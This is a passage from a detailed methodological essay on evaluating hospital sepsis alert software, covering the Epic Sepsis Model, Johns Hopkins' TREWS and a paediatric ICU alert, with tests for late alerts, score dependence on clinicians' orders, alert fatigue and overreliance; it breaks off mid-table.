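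Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. The pause coincided with the rise in alerts there, so the complaints had a basis.

The count only approximates alert burden. It is based on scores crossing a threshold, so it doesn't show which alerts staff saw, and the daily cap leaves out repeats. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for patients who were getting worse. However, hospitals had mostly designed their sepsis response for bacterial infections.

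The count also doesn't include how staff responded, and the complaints don't show whether nurses had begun to ignore equally accurate alerts. The software kept scoring patients throughout 2020, so in principle an analyst could have investigated this by comparing the alerts displayed before the pause with the silent alerts it would have sent during the pause. But the mix of patients and their treatment were changing week by week, which makes the two groups hard to compare.

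### The order-of-events test

To interpret a response, an analyst first has to know what staff had done before the alert. The order-of-events test checks, for each alert, whether someone had already ordered a blood culture, a lactate test or an antibiotic. It needs only time stamps that most hospitals keep:

1. Take the first alert of each episode and the time it fired.
2. Find the patient's earliest culture, lactate and antibiotic orders over the previous day or so. Use the time of the order, since the blood draw or infusion may come much later.
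3. Set aside orders that don't reflect suspicion, such as routine antibiotics before surgery or a lactate test that a triage protocol requires for everyone.
4. Separate the alerts that followed an order from those that came before one and those with no order at all. Then repeat the analysis for each type of order.

Suppose 100 alerts fire for patients with sepsis. In 40 cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics during the previous three hours, so the alert could have prompted the first order in only the other 60. In 30 of those 60, a doctor orders antibiotics during the next three hours. An analyst who counts orders within three hours on either side of the alert finds agreement in 70 cases and could mistake this for trust in the software. An analyst who counts only new orders after the alert finds 30 and could wrongly conclude that doctors neglected 70 patients, including the 40 for whom they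 had already ordered antibiotics.

Even then, the test establishes only the sequence of events. In the hypothetical surgical case, the alert fired at 14:15 and the doctor ordered the antibiotic at 14:52. If the nurse had already decided to call the doctor before opening the chart, the log would show the same times.

In the conference abstract *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis More Quickly?*, Shimabukuro, Kangelaris and colleagues applied a simple version of the test to a customised alert in Epic's record system at the University of California, San Francisco. This alert was not the Epic Sepsis Model. Among 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis, it fired before the first antibiotic order for 5,487 and after it for 1,597, or 22%. Including alerts that fired after a culture or lactate test could only have raised that share.

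At triage, only 9.8% of the patients with late alerts had at least two of the standard signs of inflammation (abnormal temperature, pulse, breathing or white-cell count), compared with 48.0% of the others. Doctors apparently suspected sepsis in some patients before the measurements satisfied the rule.

Patients whose alert fired before the antibiotic order received antibiotics a median of 0.9 hours later than those whose alert fired after it. Patients enter the second group only if a doctor orders antibiotics before the alert fires, so that group favours patients who were treated quickly, and the difference doesn't mean that early alerts slow doctors down. Analysts who use the order-of-events test to classify alerts should therefore not compare treatment times between the classes.

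A small study of Epic's own model found similar delays. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* reports on a 2019 Louisiana study of 226 emergency patients by Daniel Burgin and colleagues. Many alerts came well after the antibiotic order, and several septic patients never triggered an alert. A physician panel judged that 21 patients had sepsis by the current definition. Among those whose scores reached the alert threshold, the antibiotic order came a median of five minutes before the score reached it.

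Yet across all patients, doctors ordered antibiotics a median of 90.5 minutes after triage when the score reached 6 and 131.5 minutes when it stayed lower. Very sick patients tend both to score higher and to get treatment sooner, and an antibiotic order can itself raise the score, so this 41-minute difference could arise even if the alert had no effect. A hospital could still easily present it as a benefit of the alert.

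Some studies compare the alert with the onset of sepsis instead. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), half of the first version's alerts for septic patients in Houston came after onset. The alert was a pop-up that appeared when someone opened the chart, which may explain some of the delay.

Sepsis onset is also too late a reference point for judging whether an alert is early. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert could therefore come several hours before the official onset and still come after a doctor would have started treatment.

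### When the score uses the doctor's own orders

The score can produce late alerts because its inputs include antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor becomes worried about a patient at 10:00 and orders cultures and an antibiotic. At 10:15 the software recalculates the score with the antibiotic order included, and the score passes the threshold. The resulting alert reflects a suspicion the doctor has already acted on. If she dismisses it, she appears to have overridden a correct warning. If a nurse gives the antibiotic at 10:50, staff appear to have responded to the alert within 35 minutes.

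*Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* describes a score that increased by an unknown amount in response to antimicrobial orders. The researchers therefore used the score from 15 minutes before the first antimicrobial or culture order.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this timing affects the accuracy of the first version of Epic's model. They analysed 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan between 2018 and 2020, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a lactate test, culture, antibiotic or fluids before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time removing more of the later scores.

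| Scores included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before sepsis criteria met | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the first such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The positive predictive value of 5% in the last row is about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random, since 4.9% of all patients had sepsis. The AUROC fell furthest, to 0.53, when the researchers cut off the scores at the blood-culture order alone. Cutting them off at the order for fluids hardly changed it (0.61). Doctors tend to order cultures when they seriously suspect an infection, so this fits the idea that the score reflects their suspicion.

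Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, made the same point in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. Epic replied that other organisations had studied the model in clinical use, with different workflows, and had published favourable results for patients. Whether using the model helps patients is a separate question from whether its score predicts sepsis before the first order, and the randomised trial of the model's alerts is better evidence on patient benefit. A score that is no better than chance before the first order could still lead to faster treatment after it, for instance by reminding a busy team to give an antibiotic.

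But echoing cannot explain the whole drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without using current orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Any model has less information to use early in a stay, although the AUROC of Epic's model fell further (by 0.15, against 0.09).

Differences in observation time may also help explain why the AUROC fell below 0.5. The researchers used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within five hours of admission, and the first order usually came even earlier. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. If the software scored them until they went home, they had far longer to reach a high score, which would lower the AUROC even for a model that never used a doctor's order.

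The second version seems much less dependent on clinicians' orders. In the four-system validation, the AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers moved the cut-off from the sepsis criteria to the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. The model's alerts were live at the time, so they may have prompted some of those orders.

Dutta and colleagues avoided that problem by running the model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. Counting only the scores from before the first culture or intravenous antibiotic order did not lower the AUROC for Sepsis-3. Counting only those from before the first lactate order lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75, but a second measure, which depends on how many of the alerts are correct, improved from 0.24 to 0.38. These opposite changes suggest that the lactate cut-off also changed the mix of patients, with sepsis more common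 among those who remained, so the fall in AUROC is hard to interpret.

### Clinical judgement as a predictive shortcut

*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this problem. Developers already look for data leakage, in which a model uses information that did not exist at the time of the prediction, such as a discharge code. Yang and colleagues are concerned with information that was available but reflects a doctor's existing suspicion. If a doctor orders an unplanned lactate test at 10:00, a model can legitimately use that order at 10:15, and may predict better as a result. But its accuracy then depends on a doctor already being worried, so it doesn't show how well the model performs for patients nobody is worried about, for whom an early warning would be most useful.

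Models learn such shortcuts because training strengthens their use of any input that predicts the outcome, whether it describes the patient's condition or the doctor's opinion of it. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models used only administrative data and records of what the care team did. Without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, these models came close to the accuracy published for models that used the full record.

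Removing orders from the inputs would not entirely solve the problem, since a worried nurse also takes vital signs more often. Clinicians' judgement also affects the outcome label, because a patient is usually labelled as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture and antibiotics.

Yang and colleagues recommend choosing a "recognition proxy", an event in the record that stands for the moment clinicians became suspicious, such as a note, a test order or the first treatment. Researchers should then evaluate only the predictions made before that event, and check whether the result changes with a different proxy. This applies the order-of-events test to a model's accuracy.

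They set a higher standard for any claim that a model detected a change before clinicians did. Reviewers have to read the record as it stood at successive times, without knowing what happened next, and judge whether a meaningful change was recognisable at each time. Suppose reviewers find no change at 06:00 but see one at 10:00, and the first order comes at 13:00. An alert at 11:00 counts as recognition two hours before the order. An alert at 05:00 counts as a forecast, because no change was recognisable yet, and one at 08:00 could be either.

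Yang and colleagues are right that high accuracy over a whole stay doesn't show that a model detects sepsis before doctors do. How much this matters in practice is less clear, because they present no data of their own and the figures they cite for Epic's model vary so much. The first version's AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.47 when predictions after the first order were excluded, but the second version's barely changed, although Dutta and colleagues list medication administration and procedures among its inputs. So a model can have access to clinicians' actions without depending heavily on them. Yang and colleagues accept that each model needs its own test. They also warn that the size of such a drop does not measure the contribution of clinical judgement, and Kamran and colleagues' comparison model supports this.

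The proposed reviewers are also less independent than they seem. A reviewer looking at the record for 10:00 can see the result of a lactate test that a worried doctor ordered at 08:30, and may infer the doctor's suspicion from it. The model's score can reflect the same clue. Hiding unplanned tests would remove that clue, but it would also remove information about the patient. The review would still be useful for a sample of disputed alerts, but it can't replace the cruder comparison of time stamps.

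Requiring alerts to come "before recognition" is also too strict for some purposes. A doctor who has ordered a lactate test may still be undecided about antibiotics, and an alert could lead the doctor to order them. An audit should therefore separate alerts that follow a test from those that follow an antibiotic order, since only the second group came too late to prompt antibiotics.

### Repeat alerts from an unfinished form

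Late alerts are also a complaint in the intensive care unit of Michigan's children's hospital, where repeated alerts further distort the log. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (Sears, Coughlin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed two three-month periods of alerts there. The alert uses an in-house rule based on vital signs and is unrelated to Epic's model.

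When the rule fires, the child's nurse has to complete a seven-question screen. A positive screen pages the doctor or nurse practitioner to a bedside huddle. A busy nurse can silence the alert for 20 minutes by choosing "I need more time", and a colleague who opens the chart can silence it for five minutes by choosing "I'm not the patient's nurse". The alert keeps returning until someone completes the screen.

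The rule produced 895 alerts in the first period and 925 in the second, and nurses completed 503 and 532 screens respectively. Sears and colleagues classed 54% of the alerts in the first period and 51% in the second as repeats. More than 40% of alerts in each period had no matching completed screen, but because of the repeats, this figure can overstate how often nurses ignored a request. Suppose a nurse asks for more time at 10:00, 10:20 and 10:40, and completes the screen at 11:00. The log shows four alerts and three apparent refusals, although there was only one real request, which she answered an hour late.

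The analyst can solve this by grouping alerts into episodes, each lasting from the first alert until someone completes the screen or the child leaves the unit, and then measuring how many episodes ended with a completed screen and how long that took. Deleting the repeats would not work because it would leave 409 alerts in the first period, fewer than the 503 completed screens. Some of the repeats must therefore have been new requests that nurses answered.

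It was reasonable to dismiss many of the alerts quickly. Breathing treatments, suctioning and other routine care caused 15% of the alerts in the first period and 12% in the second. One child's record had a heart rate of 531, which a respiratory therapist had accepted while a vibrating vest was shaking the child's chest. Only 40 of the 503 completed screens were positive in the first period, and 12 of 532 in the second.

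Sears and colleagues also surveyed the unit's resident doctors and nurse practitioners. Of the 39 who replied, 32 said that the huddle usually came after the team had recognised sepsis and begun treatment. Eight of the 39 had never attended a huddle, so at least one of those 32 was not answering from experience. But 17 said that the huddle had led to changes in care, which supports the view that a late alert can still be useful.

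The researchers did not report when the alerts fired relative to orders, so the order-of-events test would be a useful check on these impressions. The nurses' screen had no option for a child already on treatment, and adding one would also help. The San Diego alert in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* lets nurses record that treatment or tests are in progress.

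Repeated alerts are especially likely to distort a test for fatigue. Each time an unfinished screen reappears, it adds one to the nurse's alert burden and, if the analyst counts rows, one to her failures to respond. A nurse who spends an hour resuscitating a child will seem to have received many alerts and answered few. Fatigue would produce the same pattern, but here the lack of response created the burden. To test whether alerts cause fatigue, an analyst has to count episodes rather than rows, and measure burden over a period that ended before the current episode began.

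## Johns Hopkins: whether responses fall as alerts accumulate

A test for alert fatigue needs a count of earlier alerts, a record of each response and some way to tell which alerts were correct. Johns Hopkins has all of these for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), sepsis software that its researchers developed. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2022) analysed how clinicians used TREWS at two academic and three community hospitals between April 2018 and March 2020.

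Henry, the senior researcher Suchi Saria and the university have a financial interest in the system. All three can receive revenue under a licence agreement with Bayesian Health, a company Saria founded. She and the university also own shares in the company.

### From icon to evaluation

TREWS calculates a risk score from vital signs, laboratory results, notes and the patient's history. Unlike the first version of Epic's model, it doesn't use antibiotic orders, so ordering an antibiotic can't trigger an alert. At each hospital, the developers chose a threshold that would have caught 80% of past sepsis cases there.

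When the score passes the threshold, an icon appears in the patient list, without interrupting anyone. A provider (a doctor or an advanced practice clinician, such as a nurse practitioner) can click the icon to see why the alert fired, the estimated risks of sepsis and death, and which sepsis treatments the patient has had. The provider can then confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss it, or give no answer. A nurse can look at the alert first and pass it on, but only a provider's answer counts as an evaluation.

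TREWS screened 469,419 patient encounters and flagged 31,591 (6.7%). The researchers later identified sepsis from the records, using criteria based on Sepsis-3 but adjusted for other illnesses that can resemble it. By these criteria, 9,805 patients had sepsis, and TREWS had flagged 8,033 of them (82%). Its positive predictive value was therefore 25%, about twice that of the first version of Epic's model at Michigan.

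In the table, subtracting the sepsis cases from the totals gives the column for patients without sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with an alert | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |
| Evaluated within 1 hour | 4,343 (54%) | 12,425 (53%) | 16,768 (53%) |
| Evaluated within 3 hours | 5,943 (74%) | 17,039 (72%) | 22,982 (73%) |
| Evaluated within 6 hours | 6,485 (81%) | 18,535 (79%) | 25,020 (79%) |
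| Ever evaluated | 7,603 (95%) | 20,640 (88%) | 28,243 (89%) |
| Confirmed, among those ever evaluated | 5,388 (71%) | 5,256 (25%) | 10,644 (38%) |

Clinicians at the Mayo Clinic in Rochester acknowledged only 3% of their sepsis icons, so a passive display can't fully explain the low rate. The two sites counted responses differently, though. In Rochester, every participant on duty had to e-mail about each icon, whereas at Johns Hopkins one answer from any provider was enough. Johns Hopkins also trained staff before each launch, recruited clinicians to champion the system, and sent weekly e-mails on how each unit was using it. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts TREWS with a health system where staff acknowledged 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. It gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive-care doctors who helped design TREWS, but the two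 systems differ in too many other ways to be sure that their involvement made the difference.

Providers evaluated correct and wrong alerts at almost the same speed, which makes sense because they had to open an alert to judge it. But they confirmed 71% of the alerts for patients with sepsis and only 25% of the others, whereas someone clicking at random would have confirmed both kinds equally often. Some of the gap between the two rates comes from how sepsis cases were identified, because a provider who confirms sepsis tends to order the cultures and antibiotics that later identify the patient as a sepsis case.

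A high response rate doesn't rule out fatigue. Providers who evaluate 89% of alerts overall might evaluate 95% in quiet weeks and a much smaller share after a run of alerts.

### The alert-burden regression

The researchers tested for this by comparing alerts that followed many others with alerts that followed few. The test has five steps:

1. Keep the correct alerts that could still have changed treatment. The researchers took the flagged patients with sepsis, removed those who already had an antibiotic order, and kept those who received antibiotics within 24 hours after the alert. They also removed patients whose alert fired before they had a bed in the emergency department. This left 3,775 patients.
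2. Record whether a provider entered an evaluation within three hours. Providers did so for 3,035 patients (80%).
3. Count the TREWS alerts in the same unit over the previous 24 hours. The researchers called the burden high if this count was above the unit's median and also greater than two.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a timely evaluation from several factors at once. Besides alert burden, these were the patient's age, symptoms, severity and other illnesses, the shift, the number of recent admissions, whether the provider worked in the emergency department, and whether the provider had evaluated another alert in the past 30 days.
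5. Convert the result into a risk ratio, which is easier to interpret than the odds that a logistic regression produces.

The usual way to do the conversion is to predict the probability for every patient twice, once as if the burden had been high and once as if it had been low:

$$RR=\frac{\sum_i \hat p(1,x_i)}{\sum_i \hat p(0,x_i)}$$

Here $\hat p(1,x_i)$ is the predicted probability of a timely evaluation for patient $i$ under high burden, $\hat p(0,x_i)$ is that probability under low burden, and $x_i$ is the patient's other factors, which are the same in both predictions. A ratio below 1 means fewer timely evaluations when the burden is high.

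The researchers ran a similar regression on dismissals, using 2,463 patients with sepsis who had a timely evaluation and at least four days of antibiotics (or antibiotics until death, discharge to a hospice or transfer to another hospital). Providers had dismissed the alerts for 712 of these patients. The table shows adjusted risk ratios with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Timely evaluation | Dismissal of an evaluated alert |
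|---|---|---|
| High alert burden in the unit | 0.94 (0.91–0.96) | 1.01 (0.90–1.13) |
| Many admissions in the past 3 hours | 0.99 (0.96–1.03) | 0.98 (0.86–1.12) |
| Provider evaluated an alert in the past 30 days | 1.22 (1.19–1.26) | 0.66 (0.56–0.73) |
| Emergency department provider | 1.22 (1.14–1.32) | 0.47 (0.40–0.54) |
| Alert between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. | 1.03 (1.01–1.06) | 1.12 (0.99–1.28) |
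| Alert between 3 p.m. and 11 p.m. | 0.98 (0.95–1.00) | 1.20 (1.09–1.33) |
| Alert between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. | 1.01 (0.97–1.04) | 1.19 (1.07–1.36) |

High burden lowered the rate of timely evaluation by about 6%, so if providers evaluate 82 of 100 correct alerts in time when the burden is low, they would evaluate about 77 when it is high. The effect remained significant when the researchers counted alerts over 6 hours instead of 24. But providers who evaluated an alert were no more likely to dismiss it wrongly under high burden, so the accumulation of alerts seems to have affected the timeliness of their responses more than their judgment.

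This is better evidence of fatigue than an override rate, because every alert in the analysis was for a patient with sepsis. But providers see only an icon until they click it. If a larger share of alerts were false on days with many alerts, giving every icon less priority would have been sensible rather than a sign of fatigue. An analyst can check this by comparing the positive predictive value at high and low burden.

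The burden measure is also crude. It assigns the same burden to everyone on a unit, including a doctor just back from a week's holiday and a colleague who has been on duty all day. It counts only TREWS alerts, although staff also get drug warnings and pages. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, which reports interviews with 20 users at one community hospital, mentions that the hospital previously used a pop-up alert for sepsis, so staff there may have brought habits from the older system. These errors probably make a real fatigue effect look smaller, because they put some rested clinicians in the high-burden group and some tired ones in the low-burden group.

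The confidence interval may be too narrow. The researchers calculated it by resampling patients, which treats alerts as independent. Alerts in the same unit on the same day have nearly the same burden and often the same providers, so the data contain less independent information than 3,775 independent patients would provide. Resampling whole unit-days would account for this.

### Recent use of the tool

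Providers who had evaluated an alert in the past 30 days were 22% more likely to evaluate the next one in time. This doesn't show whether alerts cause fatigue, because the variable measures whether providers responded to earlier alerts, not how many they received. A doctor who ignored 20 alerts counts as having no recent experience, while one who received a single alert and answered it counts as experienced. Clinicians who like the tool will keep using it, so recent users would be more likely to respond even if practice had no effect.

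Including past responses in the model could also hide some fatigue. If three weeks of alerts have worn a doctor down so much that she no longer opens any, the regression attributes her lack of response partly to a lack of recent experience. An analyst should run the model with and without past responses. Following each clinician from their first alert, and counting how many they have received so far, would be better still.

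### Busy days as a rival explanation

Sepsis alerts accumulate when a unit has many sick patients, which is also when its doctors have the least time to fill in a form. Workload alone could therefore produce a result like the one at Johns Hopkins. Suppose that providers evaluate 85% of correct alerts on time during quiet shifts and 70% during busy ones, and that earlier alerts make no difference:

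| | Alerts on quiet shifts | Alerts on busy shifts | Evaluated in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low alert burden | 300 | 100 | 325 of 400 (81%) |
| High alert burden | 100 | 300 | 295 of 400 (74%) |

The risk ratio is 0.91, further from 1 than the researchers' 0.94, even though none of the difference is due to fatigue. Comparing high and low alert burden separately within busy and quiet shifts gives a ratio of exactly 1 in each.

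The researchers tried to make that kind of comparison by adjusting for the shift and for admissions in the past three hours. Admissions had almost no relation to timely evaluation, which counts somewhat against workload as the explanation. But a ward with no new admissions can still be overwhelmed if two of its patients are getting worse, and the regression has no measure of staffing, patients per doctor, or how sick the other patients were.

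The dismissal results suggest that shift conditions matter. Adjusted ratios for dismissing a correct alert were about 1.2 in the evening and overnight. These are hard to interpret because the day shift's ratio was also above 1, and the three shifts can't all have more dismissals than the other two. The unadjusted ratios make more sense, at 0.87 for the day, 1.04 for the evening and 1.15 for the night. The researchers point out that emergency departments fill up during the day and stay busy past midnight, and that a hurried provider may dismiss an alert because that is quicker than completing the documentation. Night staff may also know the patients less well.

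Clinicians don't separate alert fatigue from workload. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital staff described time pressure as one reason alerts were tiring. The distinction still matters when a hospital is deciding what to change, because sending fewer alerts won't help much if the problem is too few doctors.

An analyst could separate them by timing tasks unrelated to sepsis alerts, such as signing routine orders or acknowledging abnormal laboratory results for patients without an alert. If these tasks slow down as much as alert evaluations do on high-burden days, workload is the more likely cause. The analyst should also check the time to antibiotics, in case doctors on hectic days are treating sepsis promptly but skipping the form.

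The choice of patients could also hide harm. The regression excludes anyone with sepsis who received no antibiotics within 24 hours, and an ignored alert could have mattered most for those patients.

### Earlier tests on monitor alarms and reminders

Researchers had used this kind of dose-response test before on bedside monitors, which sound an alarm when a heart rate, oxygen level or other measurement leaves its set limits. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia for 210 hours. They used the video to judge whether each alarm was actionable, meaning it was correct and needed treatment or a second opinion. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward were not actionable.

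The researchers then timed how long nurses took to come in or look through the door or window after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They grouped these alarms by how many nonactionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. Times in the table are in minutes.

| Nonactionable alarms in the past 2 hours | 0–29 | 30–79 | 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
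| Intensive care: alarms timed | 70 | 122 | 27 |
| Intensive care: observed median | 1.6 | 6.3 | 16.0 |
| Intensive care: modelled time | 2.8 | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Ward: alarms timed | 159 | 211 | 58 |
| Ward: observed median | 9.8 | 11.6 | 8.3 |
| Ward: three-quarters answered by | 17.8 | 22.4 | 57.6 |
| Ward: modelled time | 7.7 | 11.5 | 15.6 |

The modelled times rise steadily in both places, but the observed ward times do not. Half of the alarms in the highest-exposure group got a response within 8.3 minutes, faster than in either of the other groups. However, the time needed to answer three-quarters of that group's alarms jumped to almost an hour, a delay that the median alone would not show.

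Bonafide and colleagues compared exposure levels within each nurse in one of their tests, so differences between quick and slow nurses can't explain the whole pattern. However, their sample was too small to adjust for workload or for how sick the child was, and they concluded only that fatigue could explain the pattern. Because they counted alarms from the same patient, the nurses may instead have been learning which patients' alarms were usually false. A nurse who has checked a baby 40 times and found a loose sensor each time has good reason to respond more slowly to the next alarm. "Potentially critical" describes only the type of alarm, so the later alarms may have been less accurate than the earlier ones.

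The group later filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours and tested several explanations together. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), response times depended on how long the nurse had been working, how severe the patient's condition was and how many patients each nurse had. An analysis of sepsis alerts should include at least the hours since the clinician's shift began and the number of patients in their care. Hospitals can usually get both from rosters and bed records, though matching these to an alert log takes effort.

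Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined whether alert fatigue comes from overload, in which clinicians have too much information to pick out what matters, or from desensitisation, in which they respond less to an alert the longer they have been exposed to it. They studied 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City, who received almost 1.3 million reminders about vaccines, screening and similar care over three and a half years.

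Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. The number of visits a clinician handled per year made no difference. Responses to new reminders generally did not fade after launch. Only one of six had an early peak followed by a decline, and it was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere by the end of the season.

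The three comparisons seem to favour overload over both workload and desensitisation, but each is weaker than it looks. Visits per year is a poor measure of pressure, since a part-time doctor can be rushed every day she works. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

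The overload result comes from comparing different clinicians, rather than the same clinician at busier and quieter times. Clinicians who receive more reminders per visit may have patients with more complicated problems, for whom more of the reminders are unsuitable. Refusals can also cause repeats, because a doctor who declines a screening reminder may see it again at the next visit, just as an unfinished form kept returning to nurses at Michigan's children's hospital. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats when they had overridden the original reminder, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. A doctor who dislikes a reminder will therefore accumulate both repeats and refusals, even if she isn't fatigued.

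The Johns Hopkins test avoids part of this problem because it counts alerts across the unit over the previous day. Most of these are for other patients, so a refusal in one case doesn't create the next alert. Unlike the two earlier studies, it analyzes only correct alerts. Its weakness, which it shares with the research on hospital monitors, is that sick patients cause both alerts and work.

### Confirmation and earlier antibiotics

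The best-known result from TREWS is that, among patients with sepsis, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a provider confirmed the alert within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.66–2.00). According to Henry and colleagues, the comparison group included patients whose alert a provider had dismissed, confirmed later or never addressed.

Doctors confirm an alert when they believe the patient has sepsis, and the same belief leads them to order antibiotics. For many patients in the comparison group, a doctor had looked at the alert and decided the patient didn't have sepsis, so we would expect faster antibiotics in the confirmed group. A doctor may even order antibiotics before confirming the alert. In the hypothetical surgical case, the doctor could order the antibiotic at 14:52 and fill in the TREWS form at 14:55. The analysis excluded patients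 whose antibiotics were ordered before the alert, but not those whose antibiotics were ordered between the alert and the confirmation.

The researchers also compared patients who had any timely evaluation, whether it confirmed or dismissed the alert, with those who had none. The difference shrank to 1.12 hours. This fits the idea that clinicians' belief that a patient had sepsis explains some of the larger difference, though the two differences can't simply be subtracted because the groups contain different patients.

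Differences in when doctors reach the bedside could explain much of the remaining gap. Suppose the icon has no effect, and doctors fill in the form and order antibiotics when they reach the bedside. If they reach half of the patients after one hour and the other half after five, the group with timely evaluations will get antibiotics four hours sooner, only because their doctors arrived sooner.

Other biases reduce the estimated benefit. A doctor who recognises sepsis immediately and never opens the TREWS page adds a very fast treatment to the comparison group. The analysis also kept only patients who received antibiotics within 24 hours, which excluded the longest delays, and these were probably more common after a dismissal. The true benefit could in principle be larger than 1.85 hours, but the link between belief and treatment makes a smaller one more likely.

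Adjusting for age, severity and the other recorded factors only changed the estimate from 1.90 to 1.85 hours, so those factors are unlikely to explain the difference. But the records don't show what the doctor would have thought without the alert, which is the most important factor.

Later writers have nevertheless described the association as causal. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis*, a review, reports that TREWS "led to" the 1.85-hour reduction and to fewer deaths among patients whose clinicians responded promptly. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the evidence as a "prospective multisite trial". "Prospective" means that the data came from alerts as they happened in live use, and doesn't imply that patients were randomly assigned to have alerts displayed.

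Comparing deaths between patients whose alerts got a prompt response and all other patients is especially risky. Among the patients in the dismissal analysis, providers were 46% more likely to dismiss a correct alert when the patient's acute illness was more severe than average. Severely ill patients are also more likely to die, however providers respond to the alert. An analysis can adjust for a severity score, but the score captures only part of what a doctor sees at the bedside.

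### Confirmed alerts without sepsis

The same counts offer a first look at overreliance. Providers confirmed 10,644 alerts, of which 5,388 were for patients who had sepsis by the retrospective label. The other 5,256 confirmations were for patients who did not:

$$\frac{10{,}644-5{,}388}{28{,}243-7{,}603}=\frac{5{,}256}{20{,}640}\approx 25\%$$

Providers agreed with about a quarter of the wrong alerts they evaluated, and nearly half of the patients whose alerts they confirmed did not have sepsis according to the label. These confirmations may not be commission errors, because the log records only the provider's opinion, and the researchers did not report how many of these 5,256 patients received antibiotics.

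Many of the providers might have suspected sepsis without the alert. If they would have done so in 20% of these 20,640 patients, the alert would account for only about 1,100 of the confirmations. The real figure is unknown because TREWS recorded providers' opinions only after showing them the alert. Some of the confirmations may have been correct, since the label can miss sepsis, and others may have been reasonable suspicions that later tests ruled out.

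The 25% isn't an upper limit either. A doctor can dismiss an alert and still order antibiotics to be safe, or treat the patient without opening the TREWS page. Providers never evaluated 2,918 of the alerts for patients without sepsis, so any unnecessary treatment in that group is missing from the calculation. Treatment after a wrong confirmation can also create a sepsis label, which moves the mistake from the 25% to the 71%, where it is counted as a correct confirmation.

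This also makes confirmations a poor measure of the system's accuracy. The researchers described its precision as high because providers confirmed more than a third of the alerts they evaluated, but the positive predictive value against the retrospective label is 25%. If an alert leads a doctor to a wrong diagnosis, a count of confirmations will include that alert as correct. An audit should judge accuracy by something the alert can't easily influence, and treat providers' agreement as a response that needs explaining.

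The researchers said they had no way to measure overprescription and left it to later work. Testing for overtreatment requires data on orders and doses, along with silent alerts for comparison. Johns Hopkins may already have such alerts, because TREWS ran in the background at each hospital before its launch. However, staff were being trained during the same period, which could have changed treatment before anyone saw an icon.

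## Cleveland and San Diego: where nurses pass an alert on or stop it

At Johns Hopkins, a nurse could look at an alert and pass it on, but only a provider's answer counted as a response. In many other hospitals, the alert goes to the nurse first, and the doctor may hear of it only if the nurse calls. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025), for instance, requires a ward nurse who receives an alert to notify the provider and record the notification in the chart. An alert can therefore fail because the nurse doesn't pass it on or because the doctor doesn't act on it.

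### The chain of responses

For correct alerts, an analyst can write the whole response as a product of three rates:

$$P = r \times e \times a$$

Here $r$ is the share of correct alerts that a nurse responds to, $e$ is the share of those responded to that the nurse escalates (tells a doctor about), and $a$ is the share of escalated alerts that the doctor acts on within the response window.

Suppose 500 alerts fire with a positive predictive value of 20%:

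| | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts fired | 100 | 400 |
| Nurse responds | 85 (85%) | 340 (85%) |
| Nurse tells a doctor | 68 (80%) | 85 (25%) |
| Doctor treats | 51 (75%) | 17 (20%) |

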